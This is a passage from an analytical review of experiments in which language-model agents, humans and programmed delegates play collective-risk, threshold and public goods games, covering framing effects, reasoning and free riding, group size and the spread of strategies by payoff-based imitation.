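- if it doesn't, (1 − p) × (40 − x) − (1 − p) × (40 − y) = (1 − p) × (y − x)

As long as the loss isn't certain, whoever contributes less earns more than the other, whether the group succeeds or fails.

This compares two members of the same group, and it doesn't mean that contributing less makes a player richer. Suppose five players contribute 20 each and one contributes 18, with a 90% risk of loss. The group misses its target, so the player who held back can expect to keep 2.2 units and the others 2.0. If that player had contributed 2 more, all six would have kept 20. Holding back therefore reduced that player's expected payoff by almost 18 units, even though it was still higher than the others'.

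In some mixed groups, choosing the agent that earned more than its partners would mean choosing the wrong one. When Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite played together, only 13 of 150 groups succeeded, but Qwen3-235B's players still earned 0.8 units more on average than their partners. Grok 4.20 earned between 8.2 and 14.5 units less per player than each model it was paired with, including the ones it rescued.

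### People who let a program play for them

Researchers put artificial agents into the collective-risk game before anyone tried it with these language models, using simple programs that followed a few fixed rules. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022) used the six-player game with a 90% risk of loss. Some people played for themselves, while others either chose one of five programs or set up their own to play all ten rounds for them. They couldn't change the program once the game began.

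Three of the five ready-made programs gave 0, 2 or 4 units in every round. The fourth made up for low contributions by giving only if the other players had contributed a total of 10 units or less in the previous round. The fifth gave only if they had contributed at least 10. All five stopped when the group reached its target, so none could waste money as Grok 4.20 did.

| Who made the moves | Groups that reached the target |
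| --- | --- |
| Six people | 8 of 12 |
| Six ready-made programs, chosen by people | 13 of 15 |
| Six programs that people set up themselves | 7 of 8 |
| Three people and three programs | 11 of 16 |

Fernández Domingos and colleagues suggest that delegating works as a commitment, because a person who has handed the game to an agent can't stop contributing out of anger when someone else gives nothing. This is plausible, but there were so few groups that the higher success rates could easily be due to chance, even when the two kinds of delegation are counted together.

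In the mixed groups, the researchers used programs taken from groups that had succeeded, hoping these would get people to cooperate. The mixed groups succeeded about as often as groups of people alone. In the mixed groups that failed, 12 of 15 people thought the humans had contributed more, although the programs had given very slightly more. Most of the people who had delegated said they would rather play for themselves next time.

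A larger experiment, reported in *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025), found no benefit from delegation. The researchers recruited 460 people online and put them in groups of four, with a target of 80 and a 50% risk of loss. Delegators filled in a table that told their program how to respond to the others' average payment, and could add a second set of responses for later in the game. In the first game, 42 of 71 groups of programs succeeded, compared with 37 of 44 groups of people.

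Most of that gap came from the groups that could pay any whole amount from 0 to 4. Under this rule, people who played for themselves succeeded 91% of the time, and programs succeeded about half the time. When the only choices were 0, 2 and 4, the success rates of people and programs didn't differ significantly.

Groups of programs missed the target because their totals varied too much. If totals scatter evenly around the target, half of the groups will fall short even though the average equals the target. People playing for themselves could watch the total and adjust, so their groups' totals were much closer to 80. A program could also react to the other players, but only in ways its owner had thought of beforehand.

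Terrucha and colleagues do find an advantage for delegation after a failure. When the same groups were given an unexpected second game, people whose programs had failed raised their contributions, while groups of people who had failed on their own gave less than those who had succeeded. This comparison is weak because only seven groups of people had failed. The smaller groups and the lower risk, which makes contributing nothing do as well on average as contributing, may help to explain why the two experiments had different results on success.

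Delegation looked better in a simulation. Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2024), in *Committing to the wrong artificial delegate in a collective-risk dilemma*, compared mistakes that players make during the game with mistakes they make when choosing or setting up a program. A player acting directly can make a mistake in any of the ten rounds, but a person who delegates can make one only beforehand, and the wrong program may still make many of the right moves. Choosing among ready-made programs led to more success than playing directly as long as the chance of a mistake was below about 45%. For people who set up their own program, the limit was about 16%. But the simulated direct players followed the same simple rules as the programs and couldn't adjust their contributions in the last few rounds to help reach the target, which seems to be where real people had the advantage.

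### Adjusting to partners who never change

If some members of a group always behave the same way, the others can learn to adjust to them. *The art of compensation* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2024) studies this in a theoretical model where some players gradually copy whoever earns more and the rest are programs that contribute with a fixed probability. In each group, either all the programs contribute or none do, much as copies of one language model might.

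The adaptable players are reacting to how many more contributors the group needs. Suppose a group of six needs three contributors, and two of the six are programs. The four people must supply one contributor if both programs contribute, and three if neither does. If the group instead had three programs that always contribute, the people would have no financial reason to pay.

When the risk is high, the adaptable players in the model contribute much less if the programs are generous and more if the programs are stingy, so generous programs mostly change who contributes. When the risk is low, generous programs raise the success rate without reducing what the adaptable players give, probably because those players were already giving little.

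The result also depends on whether the programs replace members of the group, which removes potential contributors, or join as extra members. In the model, extra programs always help a group too small to reach the threshold by itself.

Actual play only partly fits this theory. GPT-5.6 Luna paid less from the start when Grok 4.20 paid more, as the theory predicts. But in the experiment with three people and three programs, people in successful groups chose both 0 and 4 more often than people in successful all-human groups did. Apparently some left the paying to others while some paid extra.

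### When the others might be using AI

AI may affect a group even if no AI plays. Atella-Suri and Kube (2026), in *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI*, studied people who made all their own decisions. They told some participants that nobody in their group was allowed to consult AI, and told others that they could not consult it themselves but that some of their group members might.

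Groups of four played a weakest-link game once. Each person divided 20 hours between a private project, which paid 1 coin an hour, and a joint project, which paid everyone 1.6 coins for each hour given by the member who gave least. People gave 12.6 hours on average when nobody could use AI and 10.4 when others might, a drop of about 18%. They also expected less effort from the others. In a linear public goods game, contributions fell by about 22%. (The paper gives the differences as 21% and 29% because it divides by the lower figure.)

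In the weakest-link game, people felt less close to partners who might use AI and were less confident in them. They would have responded almost the same way to any given effort from the others, so the drop in effort probably came from lower expectations. Atella-Suri and Kube had predicted the opposite, because they thought people would expect AI to point out that everyone does best by giving all 20 hours.

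Those lower expectations may have been reasonable. The researchers also asked two language models for advice on the game, 100 times each. Gemini 3 Fast recommended giving all 20 hours 95 times, while ChatGPT 5.3 Instant recommended giving 0 hours 81 times and 20 hours only 11 times. Between giving 20 hours and giving none, 20 is the better choice only if there is at least a 62.5% chance that all three partners also give 20. Three partners who independently follow Gemini's advice would all give 20 about 86% of the time. If one of them follows ChatGPT's advice instead, the chance falls to about 10%.

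The participants never saw this advice and didn't know whether anyone in their group had used AI, so the experiment measures only the effect of knowing that someone might have. With about 80 people in each condition and a single round of play, it also can't show whether the doubts would fade with experience. Atella-Suri and Kube suggest giving everyone the same AI recommendation, which might remove some of the uncertainty, but they haven't tested this.

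## How wording, reasoning and choice of model change the result

Gemini and ChatGPT gave nearly opposite advice on the same weakest-link game, so a group's result can depend heavily on which model its members use. The wording of the game's description can also change the result.

### One vote in two wordings

In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) put a life-or-death vote to 82 models from 11 families. Each model had to choose A or B as if it were a living person. In the first wording, anyone who chooses A survives, and anyone who chooses B dies if fewer than 50% choose B. In the second, anyone who chooses B dies if more than 50% choose A, and everyone survives if more than 50% choose B. Each model answered each wording 20 times in separate calls, for 1,640 answers per wording.

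The table shows the share of answers that were B for eight of the families and for all 82 models. Refusals and other unusable answers count as not choosing B.

| Model family | First wording | Second wording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral | 0% | 100% |
| Llama | 0% | 85% |
| Claude | 0% | 71% |
| GPT | 9% | 71% |
| Qwen | 5% | 71% |
| GLM | 4% | 46% |
| Gemini | 0% | 38% |
| DeepSeek | 25% | 35% |
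| All 82 models | 4.3% | 68.8% |

Claude models gave no usable answer in more than a quarter of trials, but all their usable answers were A with the first wording and B with the second. DeepSeek's rise of 10 percentage points could be chance, since it comes from only three models. Wang and Zhang set the models' randomness very low, so each model mostly repeats its most likely answer, and the 1,640 answers provide much less evidence than 1,640 independent ones would. The overall gap is still far too large to be chance.

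### Why B is not clearly the cooperative choice

In a threshold public goods game, reaching the threshold leaves people better off than if nobody had contributed. Wang and Zhang treat the vote as such a game and the second wording as the cooperative one, but everyone survives this vote if all choose A, just as they do if most choose B. People die only when some choose B but are in the minority.

A voter who cares only about surviving should choose A, which is always safe. A voter who counts every life equally might choose either, depending on what they expect others to do. Suppose 101 people vote. If exactly 50 of the other 100 choose B, one more vote for B saves 50 lives, but if fewer than 50 do, that vote adds a death. If the others decide independently with the same probability, choosing B saves lives on average only when that probability is above about 42%. Someone who expects nearly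 everyone to choose A should do the same, even if they count every life equally. The second wording may have changed what the models expected other voters to do without making them more cooperative.

The wordings also aren't quite equivalent. With the first, people who chose B survive an exact 50–50 split, while the second leaves that case undefined. This would hardly matter in a vote of all humanity, but the differences in emphasis might. Readers of the first wording are told outright that A is safe but have to infer that everyone can survive, and the reverse is true for the second. Wang and Zhang changed all of these things at once, so their experiment can't show which change affected the answers. They also suggest that isolation makes models more sensitive to wording, but didn't run a version with communication for comparison.

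### Many copies reading the same words

Wang and Zhang only counted answers, but if those answers had been votes, the 4.3% who chose B with the first wording would have died, and nobody would have died with the second. In a separate vote among the Gemini models, nobody would have died with the first wording, because none of them chose B. With the second, the 38% who chose B would have died, because they were less than half. Persuading more voters to choose B causes more deaths unless it brings the total past half.

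An undated online poll by Opper used a third wording of much the same vote. The option that needed a majority got 25 of 49 votes. With one vote fewer, the other 24 people who chose it would have died in the poll's scenario.

A change in wording matters more when many copies of a model read it. Suppose 1,000 copies decide independently and the group needs 500 contributors. If each contributes with probability 0.55, the group succeeds more than 99.9% of the time. If a new wording lowers that probability to 0.45, the group succeeds less than 0.1% of the time. In a group of five that needs three contributors, the same change lowers the success rate only from 59% to 41%. Random differences between copies largely cancel out in a large group, but a shift that affects every copy does not. Testing a single copy 20 times could easily miss a change of 10 percentage points.

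Using models from several companies gives only partial protection. Ten of the eleven families moved significantly toward B. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than they would by chance. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) argues that, in simulated financial markets, misleading commentary that every agent reads can cause the same errors in different model families.

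### A suggested contribution

Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026), in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, tested the effect of wording in an ordinary threshold game. Four players each choose once to give from 0 to 30 tokens. They lose their contributions if the total is below 60, so the fair share is 15. The prompt contained a pre-filled contribution of 0, 15 or 30, followed by one of four sentences about it. The researchers measured how much this raised the probability that a model would give the pre-filled amount.

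| What the sentence tells the model | Average rise, in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| The value is pre-selected, but the model can change it | 41 |
| The value is pre-filled, and the model may keep it or choose another | 43 |
| The value is shown by default, and the model should select whatever it prefers | 15 |
| The system suggests the value, and the model should choose its preferred number | 32 |

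The seven models behind these averages differed sharply. GPT-5.4 and Gemma 4 31B hardly responded to any of the sentences. When given the first sentence, Llama 3.3 became 96 percentage points more likely to choose an amount other than its usual one.

Suppose four copies of a model would each give 15 if left alone, and a pre-filled 0 independently changes each copy's choice with probability 0.41. All four then give 15 only 12% of the time, compared with 52% if the probability is 0.15. A pre-filled 15 could help the group through the same tendency, because it directs every copy to the fair share. Montero-Porras and colleagues measured single choices with reasoning switched off, so they can't show whether the effect lasts once agents see what others gave.

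Other changes in wording have had much smaller effects. Kumar and colleagues compared a formal and a conversational prompt across their six games, and the distance from the group's best outcome differed by only 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1. When Huynh and colleagues paraphrased the prompt in the collective-risk game, only one of the five models changed much. Perhaps rephrasing matters less when it keeps the same emphasis, but its effect on any particular model is hard to predict. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), copies of Llama 3.1 failed to agree on a convention with the standard prompt but always agreed on one with at least one altered version. A finding that agents can't coordinate may therefore be as sensitive to the prompt as a finding that they can.

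### Reasoning models and free riding

Many newer models can work through a problem at length before they answer. In Wang and Zhang's vote, wording had less effect on answers that came with visible reasoning. The change in wording raised the share of B answers from 5% to 81% without visible reasoning, and from 0.3% to 25% with it. Reasoning may not be the cause, because the two sets of answers came largely from different models.

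*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known evidence that reasoning makes models less cooperative. Its game is linear, with no threshold. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds and received 20 tokens in each. They first chose between two groups, one of which let members spend extra tokens to reward or punish each other. They then decided how much to contribute to their group's pool, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally among that group's members.

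In the table, a free rider is an agent that gave 5 tokens or fewer in a round.

| Model | Average contribution out of 20 | Free riders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
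| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

The five reasoning models, shown in the bottom rows, all gave less than any of the other four models. The written justifications fit this pattern. In one, o1-mini wrote that giving nothing would maximise its own payoff because its group had no way to enforce cooperation.

All five rows come from OpenAI models, so the table can't separate the effect of reasoning from other features of their training. The three o3-mini rows are closer to a direct test, and their average contributions rose with reasoning effort. But this evidence isn't firm either, because the high-effort row and the o1-preview row each come from a single run.

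In comparisons of the same model with and without extended reasoning, the model cooperated about equally often. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* reports results from games such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players earns more by not cooperating, whatever the other does. The two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.3% and 39.8% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without extended reasoning and 26.5% with it. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent models consistently refuse to cooperate in dilemmas played only once, with or without reasoning.

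### From linear games to threshold games

Even if reasoning increases free riding in linear games, it may not do so in threshold games. In a linear game, a player who cares only about money and calculates correctly will always give nothing, but in a threshold game the same player will contribute when their contribution decides whether the group reaches the threshold. Better reasoning could therefore raise contributions when players can tell that the group needs theirs, and lower contributions when they think it doesn't.

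Some reasoning models do seem to follow incentives closely. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 always cooperated in a "harmony game", where cooperating earns the most whatever the partner does, though each model played it only once per condition. In the main experiment, the models cooperated 91% of the time with generous partners and 18% with exploitative ones.

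Following incentives may not be enough for a group of copies to succeed. Groups of GPT-5.6 Luna often failed in the collective-risk game because several players each skipped a payment when the group could spare only one. A player that expects its copies to make the same choice could avoid this mistake, because it would realise that if it skips, they all will. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) looked for this kind of cooperation in a related model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found no sign that it cooperated with copies because it could predict their behaviour.

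Kumar and colleagues provide the most relevant data on reasoning, since their six games include a collective-risk game and a weakest-link game. Averaged over all six games, reasoning versions of models were 0.02 further from the group's best outcome, with a 95% interval from 0.07 closer to 0.11 further away. That rules out a large average effect in either direction but not a moderate one, and reasoning could still help in some games and hurt in others.

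### Model families and newer versions

Differences between models are easier to establish than the effect of reasoning. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* reports cooperation rates ranging from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Newer versions did not consistently cooperate more or less than older ones. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while Google's Flash models rose from 8.3% to 56.8% over several generations. A company that updates its agents to a newer model may therefore unintentionally change how they play.

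Models differed much less in coordination games, a category that included two stag hunts, with scores ranging from 0.62 to 0.85. But the choice of model can still matter a lot between models that don't habitually free ride. With the standard prompt, Qwen3-235B's groups nearly always missed the collective-risk target, while Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's groups never missed it.

*OpenSocialJax* (2026) is the nearest test of late-2026 models, though it did not test whether agents can meet a fixed threshold. In its public goods game, cleaning is costly to the agent that does it but lets apples grow for everyone. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 31B kept cleaning and earned high returns, although participation in cleaning declined somewhat even with Claude. GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash cleaned less in later trials and earned less. Greater capability evidently hasn't removed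 free riding.

### Games and performance on team tasks

Kumar and colleagues also tested whether play in their games predicts how well the same 41 models work in teams. Four teams of two or three agents prepared data, built models, evaluated them and wrote a scientific report, all on one shared budget. The datasets were synthetic, so the correct findings were known. Another model scored the reports for accuracy, quality and completeness.

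The table gives the estimated change in each score, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the behaviour in a game rises by one standard deviation. The estimates are regression coefficients that control for model size, benchmark scores and behaviour in the other games.

| Behaviour in the game | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contributing in the collective-risk game | +0.002 | +0.013 | −0.023 |
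| Effort in the weakest-link game | +0.019 | −0.039 | −0.096 |
| Contributing to one's own group in a linear public goods game | −0.052 | +0.151 | −0.268 |
| Drawing on a shared pool for team production | −0.023 | −0.162 | −0.232 |
| Taking from a common pool | −0.065 | +0.651 | +0.043 |
| Taking from a common pool when players can punish each other | +0.020 | −0.520 | +0.311 |

Play in the collective-risk game barely predicts accuracy. One reason may be that a high average contribution isn't necessarily good play. Ten players needed 100 tokens over ten rounds, so the fair share was 1 token each per round, but some small models gave around 9. The paper gives the fair share as about 1.25, which would be right for eight players. A measure of how often groups reached the target without contributing more than needed might predict accuracy better.

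The table gives mixed support for Kumar and colleagues' conclusion that cooperative play robustly predicts team performance. Models that gave more in the linear game produced less accurate and less complete reports. The two common-pool rows have large coefficients with opposite signs for quality, which often happens when two predictors measure nearly the same thing.

The estimates are probably also less certain than they look. The regression uses 3,473 combinations of model and task conditions, but behaviour in the games varies only between the 41 models. The regression has no separate term for other differences between models, so it treats repeated results from one model as more independent than they are.

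One prompt change tested the connection more directly. In the games, asking agents to consider what others were thinking moved their play 0.035 closer to the group's best outcome. The same kind of prompt raised completeness by 0.023 in the team tasks but had no detectable effect on accuracy or quality.

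## From four agents to hundreds

Most experiments with language models in threshold games use between four and ten agents, but a company may run hundreds at once. Even if each agent behaves the same way in a large group as in a small one, the group's chance of success changes with its size.

### The same agents in a larger group

The table gives a group's chance of success when half of its agents must contribute and each contributes with an average probability of 0.45 or 0.55.

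| How the agents decide | 4 agents | 64 agents | 256 agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independently, with probability 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Independently, with probability 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Independently, with probability 0.35 on half of all days and 0.55 on the rest | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| All alike, contributing with probability 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

As in the earlier example with 1,000 copies, luck averages out in a large group. At 0.45, a group of four often succeeds because two of its members happen to contribute, but a group of 256 rarely succeeds.

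But copies that read the same prompt may not decide independently. If they all make the same choice, as in the last row, group size makes no difference. In the third row, a milder case, something all the agents share, such as the wording of the day's instructions, raises or lowers everyone's willingness together. A group of 256 then succeeds about half the time instead of 6% of the time, even though the average agent is no more willing. The group nearly always succeeds on days when willingness is high and nearly always fails on days when it is low, so a test on a single day would be of little use for predicting the next day's result.

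Agents can also influence one another as they play. Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, studied a coordination game and found that interaction could magnify individual agents' biases, create new ones or override the agents' individual preferences. These effects didn't grow steadily with group size. According to UPC's summary of the study, *Group size effects in multi-agent large language model (AI) systems*, the dynamics become almost deterministic beyond a critical size. The game has no threshold and very little context, so the study doesn't show what the critical size would be in a threshold game. But it supports the researchers' advice, reported by City St George's, University of London, to test a range of group sizes.

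### Strategies written in advance

If an experimenter asks a model for every move, a 20-round game with 256 agents takes 5,120 requests. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, avoided this by asking models for whole strategies. Each model first described a strategy in words and then translated it into code, which played the game without further requests to the model. The code can react to what happens in the game but can't be revised during play. A developer could also read it before deploying an agent.

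The three models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, all set to reason only briefly. For each game, each model wrote 512 "Collective" strategies and 512 "Selfish" ones. The prompts described Collective strategies as altruistic, benevolent, collective or prosocial, and Selfish ones as individualistic, opportunistic, self-interested or selfish.

In the threshold game, an agent that doesn't contribute in a round keeps 1 point. If at least half of the group contributes, every agent receives 2 points, including those that kept their point. The agents learn only how many others contributed in earlier rounds. Willis and colleagues call the game a collective-risk dilemma, but it involves no random loss and contributions don't carry over between rounds. It therefore amounts to 20 separate threshold games without a refund.

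They measure results by *welfare efficiency*, the group's total payoff rescaled so that 0 is the worst possible total and 1 (or 100%) is the best.

| Contributors in a round | Total payoff, group of 4 | Welfare efficiency | Total payoff, group of 64 | Welfare efficiency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4 | 14% | 64 | 24% |
| One fewer than half | 3 | 0% | 33 | 0% |
| Exactly half | 10 | 100% | 160 | 100% |
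| All | 8 | 71% | 128 | 75% |

The scale is easy to misread, because a group of 64 that never contributes anything still scores 24%.

An agent that contributes gives up half as many points as it receives if the group succeeds, as in the experiments by Dawes and colleagues. An agent that cares only about its own points should therefore contribute only if it is at least 50% likely to be pivotal. If the others all contribute independently with the same probability, the chance of being pivotal is at most 44% in a group of 4 and 10% in a group of 64. But the history could give some agents a reason to contribute. If exactly half of the group contributed in the last round and everyone expects the same agents to do so again, each of those agents is pivotal.

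### How often the strategies contribute

Willis and colleagues compared the strategies by running each one against all 5,461 possible histories of a four-player, seven-round game. The table gives the average contribution rates, alongside those for a linear public goods game.

| Model | Collective, threshold game | Selfish, threshold game | Collective, linear game | Selfish, linear game |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
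| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79% | 19% | 68% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 70% | 22% | 39% | 14% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 91% | 24% | 67% | 9% |

Both kinds of strategy contributed more in the threshold game. This fits the incentives, since a selfish agent sometimes has a reason to contribute there but never has one in a single round of the linear game. After the other players had held back, few strategies would contribute in the linear game, but many more did in the threshold game, presumably to make up a shortfall.

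The table's rates count every possible history equally, so they don't show how often strategies contribute in actual play. Because the number of histories quadruples with each round, three-quarters of them lead up to the last round. Selfish strategies were especially likely to hold back in that round, so the table probably understates how often they contribute earlier in a game. Holding back in the last round, as Qwen3-235B also did, makes less sense in a threshold game than in a linear one, because the last round has its own threshold and 2-point reward for everyone.

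### How many Collective agents a group needs

Willis and colleagues then had the strategies play one another in groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256. Each group used one model's strategies, in every possible mixture of Collective and Selfish, with 200 random draws for each mixture. Groups did best when about half of their strategies were Collective. Groups using Claude Haiku 4.5's strategies reached high welfare when about 40% were Collective, compared with about 45% for GPT-5.4 Mini and about 50% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

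The models would rank differently if every strategy contributed at its average rate. Half of the group would then be contributing once Collective strategies made up 39% of it for GPT-5.4 Mini, 52% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 58% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Claude did better than it would have at these average rates and GPT did worse, so it matters how a strategy responds to the histories that come up in play.

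One of GPT-5.4 Mini's Collective strategies, written for the linear game, shows how such a response can make a group collapse suddenly. It contributes in the first round, and after that only if at least half of the group contributed in the previous round. When copies of it play with agents that never contribute, the copies contribute in every round if they make up half of the group. If one of those copies is replaced by an agent that never contributes, the rest stop after the first round and never start again, because each contributes only after at least half of the group has.

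Groups made up entirely of Collective strategies instead had too many contributors. When all 64 agents contribute, 32 of them give up a point for nothing. As in the earlier five-player example, some surplus is still worth having when agents can't arrange who will contribute. If every agent contributed at random with the same probability, the best probability for the group would be about 77% with 4 agents, for a welfare efficiency of about 80%, and about 63% with 64 agents, for an efficiency of about 92%. The larger group needs a proportionally smaller surplus and can be more efficient. GPT-5.4 Mini's Collective strategies, with an average contribution rate of 91%, seem to contribute more than a group of either size needs.

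In groups where most strategies were Selfish, results worsened faster as the group grew, for all three models. This may be because larger groups of agents that rarely contribute are less likely to reach the threshold. By the binomial calculation, agents that each contribute 24% of the time (the average for GPT-5.4 Mini's Selfish strategies) would reach it in about a quarter of rounds in a group of 4 and almost never in a group of 64.

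### Copying whoever earns more

The mixture of strategies in these groups was fixed by the experimenters. In real use, people would choose their agents, and might change them after hearing that someone else's did better. Willis and colleagues simulated this with *payoff-based imitation*, in which users copy whoever earned more. They gave each of 512 users one of the three models and one of the two instructions, then repeated four steps for 2,000 generations:

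1. The program draws random groups until every user's agent has played four games, and adds up each agent's points. It rescales the result so that 0 is the least a single agent could earn and 1 is the most.
2. Each user looks at one other user, picked at random, and may copy that user's model and instruction. The chance of copying is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the other user's score minus their own.
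3. Occasionally a user switches at random. The model and the instruction each have a 0.25% chance of being redrawn.
4. Anyone who has changed gets a new strategy from the set for their new model and instruction. Users can't copy the code itself, because they usually don't know what their own agent's code does.

Payoffs have a limited effect on whether one user copies another. Users with equal scores copy each other half the time, and even the largest possible difference in scores changes that probability only to 73% or 27%. As the earlier comparison of large and small contributors would predict, an agent that never contributes earns 1 point more per round than one in the same group that always does, which is a third of the full range of 0 to 3 points. If that difference held over all four games, the contributing agent's owner would copy the other user with probability 58%, and the other user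 would copy back with probability 42%. The non-contributing agent's advantage adds up over many generations.

The table gives averages over the last 100 generations of 100 runs.

| Game and group size | Users with a Collective instruction | Welfare efficiency | Efficiency if nobody contributed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold game, groups of 4 | 18% | 57% | 14% |
| Threshold game, groups of 64 | 9% | 23% | 24% |
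| Linear game, groups of 4 | 40% | 65% | 0% |
| Linear game, groups of 64 | 11% | 4% | 0% |

In the threshold game, groups of 64 earned slightly less than if no agent had ever contributed. Their efficiency of 23% means a total of about 62 points a round, compared with 64 for contributing nothing. If these groups never reached the threshold, an average of about two agents per group contributed each round without effect. Groups of 4 earned about 7 points a round, compared with 4 if no agent had contributed and 8 if all of them had.

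Group size changes how much an agent loses by contributing. Suppose one agent always contributes, another never does, and both face the same random partners. The contributor gives up 1 point every round and gains 2 when it is pivotal, so it falls behind by an average of 1 − 2 × P(pivotal) points a round. With the maximum chances of being pivotal given above, the gap is at least 0.11 points a round in a group of 4 and at least 0.80 in a group of 64. Imitation therefore works against contributors in both groups, but much more strongly in the larger one.

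The linear game isolates the effect of group size less well, because a contributor's own return also falls as the group grows, from 0.5 points in a group of 4 to 0.03 in a group of 64.

Willis and colleagues reran the imitation process with weaker and stronger responses to payoffs, and with 16 games per generation instead of 4. Efficiency in the threshold game stayed between 56% and 67% for groups of 4 and between 23% and 26% for groups of 64, so the result doesn't depend much on those settings. But they ran the process with only these two group sizes, so the size between them at which groups stop reaching the threshold is unknown.

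It is harder to explain why one model spreads more than others. GPT-5.4 Mini with a Selfish instruction made up 80% of the final population in the groups of 64. Willis and colleagues attribute this to the model contributing less often than its rivals, but its Selfish strategies contributed slightly more across all possible histories. Both can be true if those strategies contribute mainly after histories that rarely occur in large groups.

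The simulated users also had no brand loyalty, lost nothing by switching, and cared only about payoffs. Willis and colleagues present the results as a sign of where such pressure leads, not as a forecast. A February 2026 version of *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* reported that newer models tended to produce worse outcomes than older ones when agents put their own gain first. The May version doesn't test this, because it compares only one model from each of three companies.

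### A larger group or a larger population

Huynh and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion about size. They also modelled payoff-based imitation, using payoffs from their six-player collective-risk games, and found that a larger population favoured the model that contributed its fair share.

In the analysis, every agent runs on one of the five models and plays with five partners drawn at random from the rest of the population. Agents copy higher earners under the same kind of rule. Occasionally, one agent switches to a new model, which either takes over the whole population or dies out before the next such switch. The aim is to find which model holds the population for the largest share of the time.

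| Risk of loss | Population of 6 | Population of 30 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | Qwen3-235B (89% of the time) | Qwen3-235B (almost always) |
| 50% | Qwen3-235B (66%) | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (almost always) |
| 90% | Qwen3-235B (47%) | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (almost always) |

With six agents, the whole population is one group, and imitation favoured the model that tends to skip its last payment. At a 90% risk, groups reached the target 47% of the time under this selection, compared with 76% for a model picked at random. When Huynh and colleagues made agents respond more strongly to payoffs, the rate under selection fell to 1%.

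The payoffs for one newcomer show why a few more agents change the result. Six Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents playing together earn 20 units each. If Qwen3-235B replaces one of them at a 90% risk of loss, it can expect 9.5 units and its Gemini partners 9.2. In a population of only these six, the newcomer earns the most, even though its arrival cuts everyone's earnings by about half. In a population of 30, it still earns 9.5 units, but a Gemini agent meets it in only 5 of 29 games on average and earns 20 in the others. Gemini agents therefore average 18.1 units, far more than the newcomer. Even in a population of seven, they would average 11.0. The winner did change at a population of seven when the risk was 90%, and at eight when it was 50%.

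Gemini, the fair-share model, can't take over from every starting point. At a 50% risk, a single Gemini newcomer would take over a population of 30 Qwen3-235B agents less than once in 100,000 attempts, because one player who pays a fair share can't get a group to the threshold when the other five don't. A single Claude Haiku 4.5 newcomer, which tends to pay slightly more than its share, would take over the same population 52% of the time. A Gemini newcomer would then replace Claude Haiku 87% of the time, so Gemini can still take over in two steps.

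The two studies' results are consistent once group size is distinguished from population size. Willis and colleagues kept the population at 512 and enlarged the group that plays together from 4 to 64, which makes each agent less likely to be pivotal. Huynh and colleagues kept the group at six and enlarged the population from which its members come, so agents also compare themselves with agents in other groups. An agent that ruins its group then falls behind agents in groups that succeed. The difference can be easy to miss because the February abstract by Willis and colleagues uses the phrase larger "population sizes", while the May version refers to larger groups.

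The groups of 64 failed even though their population was eight times the size of a group. In the analysis by Huynh and colleagues, a population of seven or eight agents was enough for groups of six. The number of contributors each game can do without is a more likely explanation for the difference than population size. In the groups of six, the fair shares add up to exactly the target, so any agent that contributes less makes its own group fail. The groups of 64 need only 32 contributors, so an agent that stops contributing keeps its point and rarely causes a failure.

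This protection weakens when failure is less likely to lead to a loss. Suppose a pure free rider joins a population of 30 in which everyone else keeps contributing 20 units. With a 90% risk of loss, its groups fail and it can expect 4 units, while the others average 16.9. With a 50% risk, it can expect 20 units and the others average 18.3, so it would start to spread. None of the five models played as a pure free rider with the standard prompt, and nobody told them to be selfish in these games, so Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's success partly reflects the opponents it faced.

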